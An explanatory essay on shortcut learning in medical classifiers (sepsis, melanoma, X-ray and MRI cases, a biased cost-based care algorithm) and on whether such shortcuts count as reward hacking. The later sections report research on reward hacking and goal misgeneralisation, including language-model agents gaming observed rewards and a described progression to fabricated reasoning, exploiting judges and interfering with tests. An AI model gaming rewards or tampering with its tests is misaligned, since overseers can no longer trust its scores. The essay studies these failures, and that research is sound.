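In the last row, 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is unsurprising, because it comes from excluding predictions made after sepsis had already begun. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 bears on whether the model gave clinicians any new information. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.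 Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients.

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, and Kamran and colleagues ran secondary analyses to adjust for this. Using the highest score from each stay may also distort the result. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for more than three days, so may have had longer to reach a high score by chance. The 0.47 is good evidence that the model gave little early warning, but it may make the model look slightly worse than it was.

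Later studies confirm that a model's measured performance depends heavily on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately.

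The result also depends on which clinical action sets the cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found little or no fall in AUC when it counted only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. Under one definition of sepsis, however, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first order for lactate, a blood test. In the Michigan study, lactate was the first sign of clinicians' suspicion in 47% of stays with sepsis. An evaluation that uses antibiotics as the cut-off can therefore include scores from after clinicians became concerned.

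The training label also has a timing problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model can therefore predict accurately when a patient will meet that definition but still be too late for when clinicians would start treatment.

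### Ink, markers and machines

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019) studied whether this ink affects a network that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) reports that when there was ink nearby, a network misclassified several harmless moles as melanoma, and its specificity dropped significantly. The 2021 study kept photographs with ink in its own data because they showed only melanomas, all of which needed removal. It acknowledged that doctors might outline the more suspicious ones, in which case the ink could still help a network tell thick melanomas from thin ones.

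Printed labels on X-rays can act in a similar way. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study by Paul Yi and colleagues of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The labels show left or right, or identify the radiographer. A radiologist examined heat maps for 500 test images and found that in 89% of them the team's first network focused on the labels. Yi's team then trained a second network on images with the labels covered, and a third on the labels alone.

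The third network could tell normal from abnormal images with an AUC of 0.638, so the labels did carry information about the diagnosis. But the first network's AUC was 0.844 and the second's was 0.857. Removing the labels did not lower the AUC and may have raised it slightly, although the heat maps alone would have suggested that the first network depended heavily on the labels. Heat maps can help identify a possible cue, but they are a poor measure of how much of a score it explains.

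Won, De Neve and colleagues (*SpurBreast*, 2025) created the correlation themselves, so there is no doubt about what the cue is. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients with cancer and trained networks to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one version of the training data, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation data, which the researchers used to choose the best network, had the same correlation. The test set was a random selection of patients.

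| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Field strength | 0.99 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Image upright or upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.81–0.85 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.71–0.85 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70–0.75 | 0.74–0.77 |

The ranges cover two kinds of network. Field strength and orientation misled both almost completely, and the same thing happened in ten repetitions with different patients. People cannot tell the 1.5-tesla images from the 3-tesla ones by eye, so a radiologist who looked through the training data would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

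The other features also matched the label perfectly but did much less harm. To do much harm, a cue apparently has to be easy for the network to detect as well as informative, and signs of the type of surgery a patient will have may be no easier to detect than the tumour. But real data rarely contain a perfect correlation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strong the correlation was during training, as the pneumonia experiment also suggested. The MRI results show what networks can do under the worst conditions, and do not establish that any breast cancer detector in use has this fault.

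Photoacoustic imaging reveals blood vessels by sending light into the body and picking up the resulting ultrasound. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) found that four machines of the same model left distinct signatures in their images, caused by noise patterns, worn sensors and the membrane on each device. The team's correction procedure removed most of the visible differences, but neural networks could still identify the machine almost perfectly. They did better than chance even with small patches of an image, so cropping would not have hidden the machine's identity.

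The images came from two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. When the imaging machine correlated with disease status in the training data, models used the machine's signature to predict the disease, according to Yesil's summary in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (2026). Such a correlation could easily arise by accident in a young field with small datasets, for example if one clinic scans the patients and another scans healthy volunteers.

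### Which checks found the faults

| Study | Cue | Score that looked good | Score after the test | Route of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital | AUC 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana; 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital | External data, separate scores for each hospital, altered pneumonia rates |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Markers, framing and other traces of the archive | High on images from the same archives | Half of the performance lost | External data, then altered images |
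| Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner, department, other patient and care details | AUC 0.78 | 0.52 | Matched comparison |
| Kamran and colleagues | Clinicians' tests and treatments | AUC 0.87, or 0.62 before the sepsis criteria | 0.47 | Comparison of scores before and after clinicians acted |
| Winkler and colleagues | Ink around moles | Specificity without ink | Significantly lower with ink | Comparison of moles with and without ink |
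| Yi and colleagues | Labels on X-rays | AUC 0.844 | 0.857 after retraining with labels covered | Expert reading of heat maps, then altered images |
| Won and colleagues | Field strength | Accuracy 0.99 | 0.52–0.55 | Known in advance; test set without the correlation |
| Won and colleagues | Image orientation | Accuracy 1.00 | 0.52 | Known in advance; test set without the correlation |
| Bender and colleagues | Individual machine | No single score | No single score | Networks trained to identify the machine |

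Tests on external data indicated a problem with the pneumonia and COVID-19 models but did not identify the cue in either case. The researchers had to change the pneumonia rates or edit the images to find it. External data might not have revealed the sepsis model's reliance on blood culture orders. Clinicians everywhere order these cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on the orders may do equally well at another hospital. Zech and colleagues made the same point about chest drains in 2018, warning that a model could generalise well and still have little clinical use.

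The matched comparisons gave clearer results and didn't require a second hospital. But Badgeley and colleagues could match patients on the scanner only because the image files recorded it, and Kamran and colleagues needed the time of every order. Their tests also depended on someone thinking of the right variable. Matching on age and sex, which were in the hip fracture data from the start, revealed nothing.

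Expert reading played a smaller part in the cases in the table than in the chest drain case, where a radiologist noticed the pattern in the model's mistakes. At Mount Sinai, people found the inverted colours only after a network had shown there was something to look for. Experts can recognise a drain or a line of ink, but they can't tell by eye which of two MRI field strengths or four identical machines produced an image. For cues like those, training a network to detect the suspected source is a useful first step, as long as someone then checks whether the diagnosis depends on it.

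Frequency in the table is a poor basis for ranking the checks, because researchers pick a test to suit the fault they already suspect, and few of these studies tried several methods on the same model to see which would have caught the problem first.

The table also doesn't show how common such faults are, because it contains only cases that someone found and published. A dramatic failure makes a better paper than a model that passes, which would make shortcuts look more common than they are. But a model with an undiscovered shortcut appears in the literature as a success, and a company that finds a fault before release may repair it without telling anyone, which would make shortcuts look rarer. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

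To estimate how common these faults are, researchers would have to choose models without regard to suspected faults and run the same tests on all of them. Even then, they would count only the faults the tests could detect. Badgeley and colleagues tested two hip fracture networks and one failed, but they had built it themselves, with a deliberately simple design, to study this kind of failure.

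## Whether a classifier's shortcut is a failure of a proxy reward

A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains and a simulated car that parks on a slip road both score well but serve people badly. However, the detector learned from labelled images, while the car's controller learned by trying actions and collecting a reward. The detector's failure is evidence about misspecified rewards only if a classifier's score works the way a reward does.

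### Prediction as a one-step action

A reinforcement learning program observes a state, chooses an action by a rule called a policy, and receives a reward. A classifier fits this description if the state is a patient's X-ray, the action is the model's answer, and the reward is the loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the average loss then raises the average reward by the same amount. Each episode lasts one step because the answer doesn't affect which X-ray comes next.

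Accuracy makes the arithmetic easier, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each group of patients g, let a(g) be the model's accuracy, p(g) the group's share of the data, and c(g) the harm that one mistake does to a patient in the group. Then:

- proxy objective = the sum over groups of p(g) × a(g)
- true objective = the sum over groups of w(g) × a(g), where the weights w(g) are proportional to p(g) × c(g) and add up to 1

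The proxy weights each group by how common it is. The true objective also takes account of what mistakes cost.

In a hypothetical example with two models, treated patients make up 80% of the data but only 10% of the clinical weight, because their doctors already know about the disease.

| | Accuracy, treated | Accuracy, untreated | Proxy (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | True objective (weights 0.1 and 0.9) |
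|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.912 | 0.639 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.890 | 0.855 |

A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will pick model A, which is much worse for patients. Training on the loss would also favour A, because if each model's confidence matches its accuracy in each group, the average loss is 0.18 for A and 0.34 for B. With the clinical weights, the average loss is 0.61 for A and 0.41 for B.

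The clinical weights in this example are extreme. They imply that a mistake on an untreated patient does 36 times as much harm as one on a treated patient. But the reversal doesn't depend on that figure, because B ranks higher at any ratio above 1.44.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders by average reward. Formally, if J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards that policy π earns under the two functions, the set must contain policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

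Models A and B are such a pair, with B as π and A as π′. B scores lower than A under the proxy (0.890 < 0.912) but higher under the true objective (0.855 > 0.639).

The definition is easy to meet. If a model loses one percentage point of accuracy on treated patients, it must gain four points on untreated patients to keep the same score under the proxy weights, but only a ninth of a point under the clinical weights. Any gain between those two amounts lowers the proxy and raises the true objective. Going from A to B is within this range, since it gains 25 points on untreated patients and loses nine on treated patients, or about 2.8 points gained for each point lost.

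Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a system can choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. With a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are safe. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean. Suppose three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy then never ranks a worse choice above a better one. But if the last room is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two above cleaning it alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. Counting every patient equally carries the same risk when one mistake of one kind matters more than several of another.

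Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so calling one hackable is weak evidence of a problem. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It means that a better score can go with worse behaviour, and experiments are needed to show whether training leads to that outcome.

Many hidden subgroups involve no such reversal. If a model misses a rare tumour only because it has seen few examples, detecting more of these tumours would improve its performance on both the proxy and the true objective. The proxy gives too little weight to the improvement but doesn't penalise it. Some of the chest drain gap may be of this kind, since the final Munich detector improved on both drained and undrained pneumothoraces.

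Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks look more like A and B, since the network that scored highest on combined data from two hospitals did worst on data from Indiana. The match is imperfect because the researchers changed the pneumonia rates between these experiments, so the networks were not scored on one fixed proxy.

Three faults can lead developers to choose a model like A. The target may be wrong, because the labels or their weights differ from what matters to patients. The target may be ambiguous, because a spurious cue fits the labels as well as the disease does. The test may also share the flaws of the training data, so the score does not reveal them.

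### When the target is wrong

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

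The software's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, without using race as an input. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and mistrust of the health system. Because of this gap, a score that predicts cost accurately underestimates how ill Black patients are relative to White patients.

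*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this a well-known case of label bias. It is also a clear case of a misspecified objective, because Obermeyer and colleagues could change the target while keeping the training method the same. They trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict chronic conditions that would flare up. They then simulated using each model to fill the programme's places, which amounted to 1.3% of the sample.

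| Patients chosen by | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

These two policies differ in the same way as models A and B, but with real patients. The cost model captures more of the costs and less of the illness than the health model does.

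Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made the share of Black patients 26.9%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the researchers retrained the software on health data and reduced the bias by 84%.

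Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice, since one aim was to save money. The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it probably understates the needs of people who see doctors less often, because they receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, and again found that Black patients were less healthy at the same score.

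A target can also be wrong even if every label is correct. In the example of models A and B, the labels correctly record the disease, but the target is wrong because it weights each type of patient only by how common that type is.

### When the target is ambiguous

If a cue and the disease predict the label equally well, the training score does not favor a model that detects the disease. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on data from elsewhere, and arbitrary details can affect which one a developer gets.

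They tested this by training a standard image classifier fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting point. The fifty versions had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which versions were most accurate on the pixelated ones.

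The medical results are similar but weaker. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images would not fully explain this. Ten versions of a skin disease model differed in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could account for the variation in three of the four types examined. The variation in the fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is only suggestive after four comparisons.

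AI safety researchers describe a related problem called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case where a system competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations, even though the designers specified the task correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a program that plays a video game and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin is at the end of the level. The program learns to go to the end, and still goes there when the coin is somewhere else. The reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish collecting the coin from reaching the end.

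An ambiguous target is therefore different from a wrong one, though the two can occur together. D'Amour and colleagues class the best-known medical shortcuts as "structural" failures rather than underspecification, citing Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' work and the ink around suspicious moles. In a structural failure, a model must use the cue to get the best possible score. A doctor who draws around a mole may know things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink can improve predictions. Every well-trained version of the network should therefore have the same defect, and training with another seed will not help.

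The boundary also depends on what a network can learn. In the breast MRI experiment, a perfect reader of scans would have gained nothing from knowing the scanner's field strength. But the networks had much higher validation accuracy when field strength matched the label, so field strength was far more useful to them than the tumour.

Large differences between models trained with different seeds are good evidence that the target is ambiguous, but agreement between them doesn't rule out ambiguity. In the stars and moons example, every seed may lead to the same shortcut if training usually settles on the simpler feature.

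### When the test has the same flaw

Pan and colleagues could tell that the parked car was a failure because they had defined and computed both the true reward and the proxy. Hospitals rarely have a numerical version of the true objective, so they rely on a test set, which usually comes from the same collection as the training data and can repeat its flaws. If 80% of the training patients have had treatment, so have about 80% of the test patients, and A scores higher than B again. If the training labels record cost, the test labels do too. This fault in the test set doesn't make a model worse during training, but it can hide the other two faults and lead developers to choose models that have them.

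D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to go beyond an ordinary test: scoring subgroups separately, testing on data that differ in a known way, and comparing a model's outputs before and after an input is edited. The table adds other checks and shows what each can detect.

| Check | Wrong label | Wrong weights | Ambiguous cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | No | No | No |
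| Separate scores for subgroups | No | Yes, if the records identify the subgroups and someone supplies clinical weights | Yes, if the records include the cue |
| Cases from another hospital | Not if it records the same label | Only if the mix of patients differs | Only if the cue is absent or less predictive there |
| Edited inputs | No | No | Yes, for a cue that someone suspects |
| Retraining with new seeds | No | No | Only if the versions learn different rules |
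| Independent measurement of the patient's condition | Yes | Only with clinical weights | Only in patients where cue and condition come apart |

The top row shows what happens when a test shares the training data's flaws. The other checks can expose those flaws because each changes something the ordinary test leaves the same.

Comparing predictions with the recorded label cannot show that the label is the wrong one. Suppose two health systems have identical records of patients' race, predicted costs and actual costs, but equally sick patients receive equal care in one system, while Black patients receive less care than equally sick patients of other races in the other. Any score that compares predictions with costs, whether for all patients or for one race, will be identical in the two systems. Even a perfect score would not distinguish them, because it doesn't measure how sick the patients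 are.

An auditor therefore needs a second measurement, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues had. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared possible targets using a statistic called AEq, which is based on how learnable each group's data are. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the target was total cost and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it was chronic conditions. The comparison works only if someone has already thought of a better target and recorded it.

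### Objections to the comparison

A reinforcement learning system usually gets feedback only on the action it took, so it must find an exploit through exploration before it can repeat it. A classifier doesn't need to explore, because a labelled X-ray determines the loss for every possible answer. Gradient descent then makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which strengthens any feature that helps. Skalse and colleagues deliberately defined optimisation broadly enough to include this process. Their definition covers any search that tends towards a higher proxy reward, and their example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training classifiers.

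A classifier also can't alter its reward. Some reinforcement learning systems might be able to, for example by interfering with the sensor that measures it. Researchers call this reward tampering, but it is only a special case of reward hacking, and the parked car didn't tamper with anything. The objection does mean that the medical cases provide no evidence about tampering, or about exploits that take many steps, such as when the boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses instead of following the course.

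The objection that a classifier has no aim is stronger, at least against the comparison with goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes systems that competently advance the wrong goal in new situations from those that merely act incompetently. A network that misses an undrained pneumothorax looks incompetent. It may also be competently sorting patients by whether they have chest drains. CheXNet's results in Munich partly fit that description, but they can be explained without attributing a goal to the network.

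The distinction matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that improving a system's model of the world can make matters worse if the system plans well but towards the wrong goal. Similarly, sharper X-rays might help a network detect drains at least as much as they help it detect the edge of a lung.

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking only by comparing the scores of policies, so the term can apply to a system that has no aim. Gradient descent can select a harmful shortcut even if nothing in the network represents the score or tries to raise it. The chest drain detector can therefore be a case of reward hacking without being evidence that AI systems seek reward.

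### More capable systems

Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, blood sugar control and a video game. They increased network size by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in separate experiments varied the length of training and the precision of the system's actions and observations. More capable systems often gained proxy reward and lost true reward. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine tasks, abruptly in four of them.

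| Mismatch between proxy and true reward | Tasks | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Same concerns, different weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different measure of the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Measured over only part of the domain | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B belong in the top row, where the results are mildest, and the health cost software belongs in the middle row. These numbers are too small to establish that wrong weights are safer. The video game with wrong weights also appears in the table as unharmed, although longer training eventually reduced its true reward. In most of the settings, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even when hacking occurred. A hospital therefore can't rule out a reversal just because a model's score correlates well with patients' outcomes.

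One of the five failures is open to dispute. In the blood sugar task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the researchers chose expected cost as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than was saved by avoiding hospital visits. Obermeyer and colleagues made the opposite choice, treating cost as a flawed proxy for health. Both choices can be defended, but the number of systems counted as misaligned depends on which one is made.

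Later evidence from language models is more mixed. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of simple grid games into text. Some of the games have an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. They trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The gap between the observed reward and the hidden score widened, and using larger models did not fix it, although the budget limited the runs at the largest size.

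Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to too little exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. More exploration might have led them to the safer strategy, which weakens the objection that classifiers can't hack because they don't explore.

The results for untrained models also complicate the link between capability and hacking. In a boat race game, one large model had a hidden score of −9.06, while a version of it that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 and completed laps. The prompts did not explain the game's objective, so part of the failure came from ambiguity. When the researchers told the weaker model to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, still well below the reasoning model's.

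Medical classifiers do not clearly follow the trend Pan and colleagues found. Simpler networks did not close the gap in the COVID-19 experiments. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, a larger network with more training data averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, against 19.7% for a smaller one. The larger network's performance still varied with the random seed, but greater capability greatly improved results on images unlike those in training.

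### One category or several

Two accounts from 2026 group shortcut learning with reward hacking. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) treat both as forms of underspecification, along with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They argue that in each case the objective doesn't specify precisely enough how a system should solve the task. Training keeps the features that reduce the loss, and the loss doesn't distinguish between two features that reduce it equally.

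Wang and colleagues instead describe a progression. Designers compress complicated human aims into a simple reward that gives different behaviours the same score. At the lowest level, a system exploits surface features, such as the length of an answer. At higher levels, it fabricates reasoning, exploits weaknesses in its human or automated judges, and finally interferes with the tests. A classifier's reliance on a spurious X-ray cue resembles the lowest level. But a classifier that only returns probabilities cannot interfere with its tests, so the medical cases are not evidence that systems progress from one level to the next.

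The argument for grouping classifier shortcuts with proxy reward failures is that the same selection process produces both. Developers choose a measurable score, training strengthens whatever improves it, and the result can be worse by the standard they care about. Researchers who study exploits in language models can therefore learn from medical cases, which often have cleaner controls and real consequences for patients.

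But these broad terms blur differences that affect the remedy. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, whereas Shah and colleagues define it as something that can happen when the specification is correct. Fel and colleagues borrow "underspecification" from D'Amour and colleagues, who use it for models with equal scores, but the parked car scores higher than the merging car on average speed. Fel and colleagues also penalise an X-ray classifier for relying on an unwanted concept, whereas their remedy for reward hacking penalises a model for expressing one in its outputs or internal activity.

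Bell and Wang found that even the word "spurious" covers different problems. A model that relies on chest drains may work well at other hospitals and still do harm, so a developer who defines the problem as poor generalisation may never look for that harm.

The differences also determine whether a repair will lower the test score. If the cue and the disease predict the label equally well, developers can steer a network towards the disease without lowering its score. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this is often possible. If the cue improves the score, removing it will make the model look worse on the original test. A hospital that wanted model B would have to accept an overall accuracy of 0.890 when a competitor could advertise 0.912.

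## Schema completion: labelling the important subgroups in advance

Schema completion means deciding in advance which subgroups matter and labelling them in the test data. The schema is a dataset's list of labels, such as the 14 findings that CheXNet learned to report, and completing it means adding distinctions that the original labels ignore. For example, a hospital can prefer model B to model A only if somebody has recorded which test patients had already been treated.

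### Writing the list and labelling the cases

Clinicians who know the disease write the list of subgroups before they see the model's results. The list might cover types of the disease, its severity, the patient's age and sex, and signs of treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a professional body could agree on a standard list, so that every developer would report the same subgroups. Each subgroup needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. Seah and colleagues, for example, counted a pneumothorax as the dangerous "tension" kind if it had pushed the structures in the middle of the chest towards the other lung.

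Experts then label the test images. Seah and colleagues used three chest radiologists, who could also consult each patient's earlier and later images and any CT report. An algorithm combined their answers, accounting for each reader's accuracy. The training data can keep its broad labels, which saves a lot of work. The developers then run the model and report each subgroup's number of cases and score, with a margin of error, beside the overall score.

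Researchers sometimes have subgroup labels but don't report performance for each subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer dataset had labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses, but the reported results covered only the broadest categories. Regulators have begun to ask for subgroup results. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022), the US Food and Drug Administration expects makers of pathology software to divide their test sets by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment, and to measure performance on each part. Neither the American nor the European rules explained how a company could show that its test set was varied enough.

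### Photographs, hips and limbs

The CIFAR-100 photographs are close to an ideal case for schema completion, because the subclass labels already existed and the researchers could treat the list as complete. When they shuffled those labels, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell to about a third of its original value. Some gaps will therefore appear in any table of subgroup scores, even if the groups are arbitrary.

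The hip fracture experiment used a network trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, with an overall AUC of 0.994. This was the Australian network that had passed Badgeley and colleagues' matching test, so it showed little sign of relying on the scanner or the patient's age. A radiologist labelled each fracture by location and appearance.

| Hip fractures | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
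| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Comminuted (in several pieces) | 169 | 1.000 |

The network missed about 12 fractures in all. If it missed 9% of the 81 cervical fractures, that accounts for about seven of the 12, although cervical fractures make up only an eighth of the cases. The estimate is rough because the published sensitivities don't quite fit the counts. For example, no whole number of fractures out of 38 gives a sensitivity of 0.900.

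Sensitivity was significantly lower for cervical and subtle fractures than overall, but AUC was not. The gap in sensitivity also depends on the threshold, since the network found all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones when the threshold was low enough to flag half of the patients without a fracture. A hospital could catch many of the missed fractures that way, but few would accept so many false alarms. Doctors also need the most help with subtle fractures, because a severely displaced hip is hard to overlook.

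MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays, has a single label that marks each case as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The overall AUC was 0.91, but it was 0.98 for metalwork, such as plates and screws, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

Rarity can't explain this result, because metalwork was the least common of the three abnormalities the radiologist labelled (11% of cases) and degenerative disease was the most common (43%). Label quality explains part of it, because the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative joints as abnormal. But the labels were also less reliable for metalwork (85%) than for fractures (92%), and the network still detected metalwork better. The bright, sharp appearance of metal on an X-ray probably matters more than label quality. If some of the mislabelled joints also served as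 normal controls in the test, even a perfect network would have scored below 1.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the MURA gap unlikely to matter to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. This gap is much wider than the one for hip fractures, so someone looking only at the scores would have had reason to think it mattered.

### Too many combinations

Labelling every subgroup becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 cases averages about one case per combination. In practice, most cases would share a few common combinations, and many combinations would have no cases. Homeyer and colleagues list 28 sources of variation in pathology images, from the patient's ethnicity to the age of the slide. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be more than 268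 million combinations.

Evaluators don't have to score every combination of attributes. With ten two-valued attributes, scoring each one separately takes 20 groups, and scoring every pair takes 180. But some failures may occur only when several attributes coincide, and a table that scores each attribute separately could miss them. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite software for head scans that seemed much worse at finding one type of bleeding when the patient also had another.

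### What nobody thought to list

A larger budget would pay for more labels, but only for subgroups that someone had thought of. The labels for CXR-14 did not include chest drains, and a radiologist added them only after noticing a pattern in the model's mistakes. A list of subgroups for breast MRI might well include tumour type and the patient's age, but it would be less likely to include the scanner's field strength, which people can't see in the images.

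Lists also go out of date as new treatments leave new shapes on X-rays and new diseases appear. A list for chest X-rays written in 2018 could not have included COVID-19. Homeyer and colleagues add that hospitals change their scanners and patient populations shift, so a test set may stop representing a product's users.

Some subgroups are on the list but hard to label correctly. Air around the lung may be invisible on an X-ray taken while the patient is lying down, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists may have missed some of these cases. If the detector missed the same cases, they would not have counted as errors, so its true performance on such patients may be worse than measured.

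### A detector trained on 124 findings

Schema completion measures gaps between subgroups. Developers can also add finer labels to the training data to try to prevent those gaps. Annalise CXR, the commercial detector that did well on patients without drains, was trained on labels for 124 findings. Seah and colleagues tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations from Australia and the United States.

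| Patients | AUC, ordinary pneumothorax | AUC, tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

This is evidence against the idea that a broad diagnosis must hide a badly served group. The score for patients without drains compares them only with other patients without drains, so the detector had to find the collapsed lung rather than the drain.

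No subgroup did worse than the whole test set by the study's standard, but that standard allowed the AUC to fall by 0.05. That margin is generous for such an accurate detector, since a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple its ranking errors. The largest actual fall was much smaller, at 0.013, with a confidence interval that extended to 0.030.

The study did not include a second network trained on the same images without the finer labels, so it can't show that those labels prevented the problem. Seah and colleagues note that the detector was already very good at finding pneumothorax. They suggest it might rely more on misleading cues for findings that are harder to see.

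Nine of the 11 researchers worked for the developer, Annalise.ai, as employees or on secondment, and Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two. The company now sells its radiology products under the name Harrison.ai and lists Seah and colleagues' study as evidence on its website.

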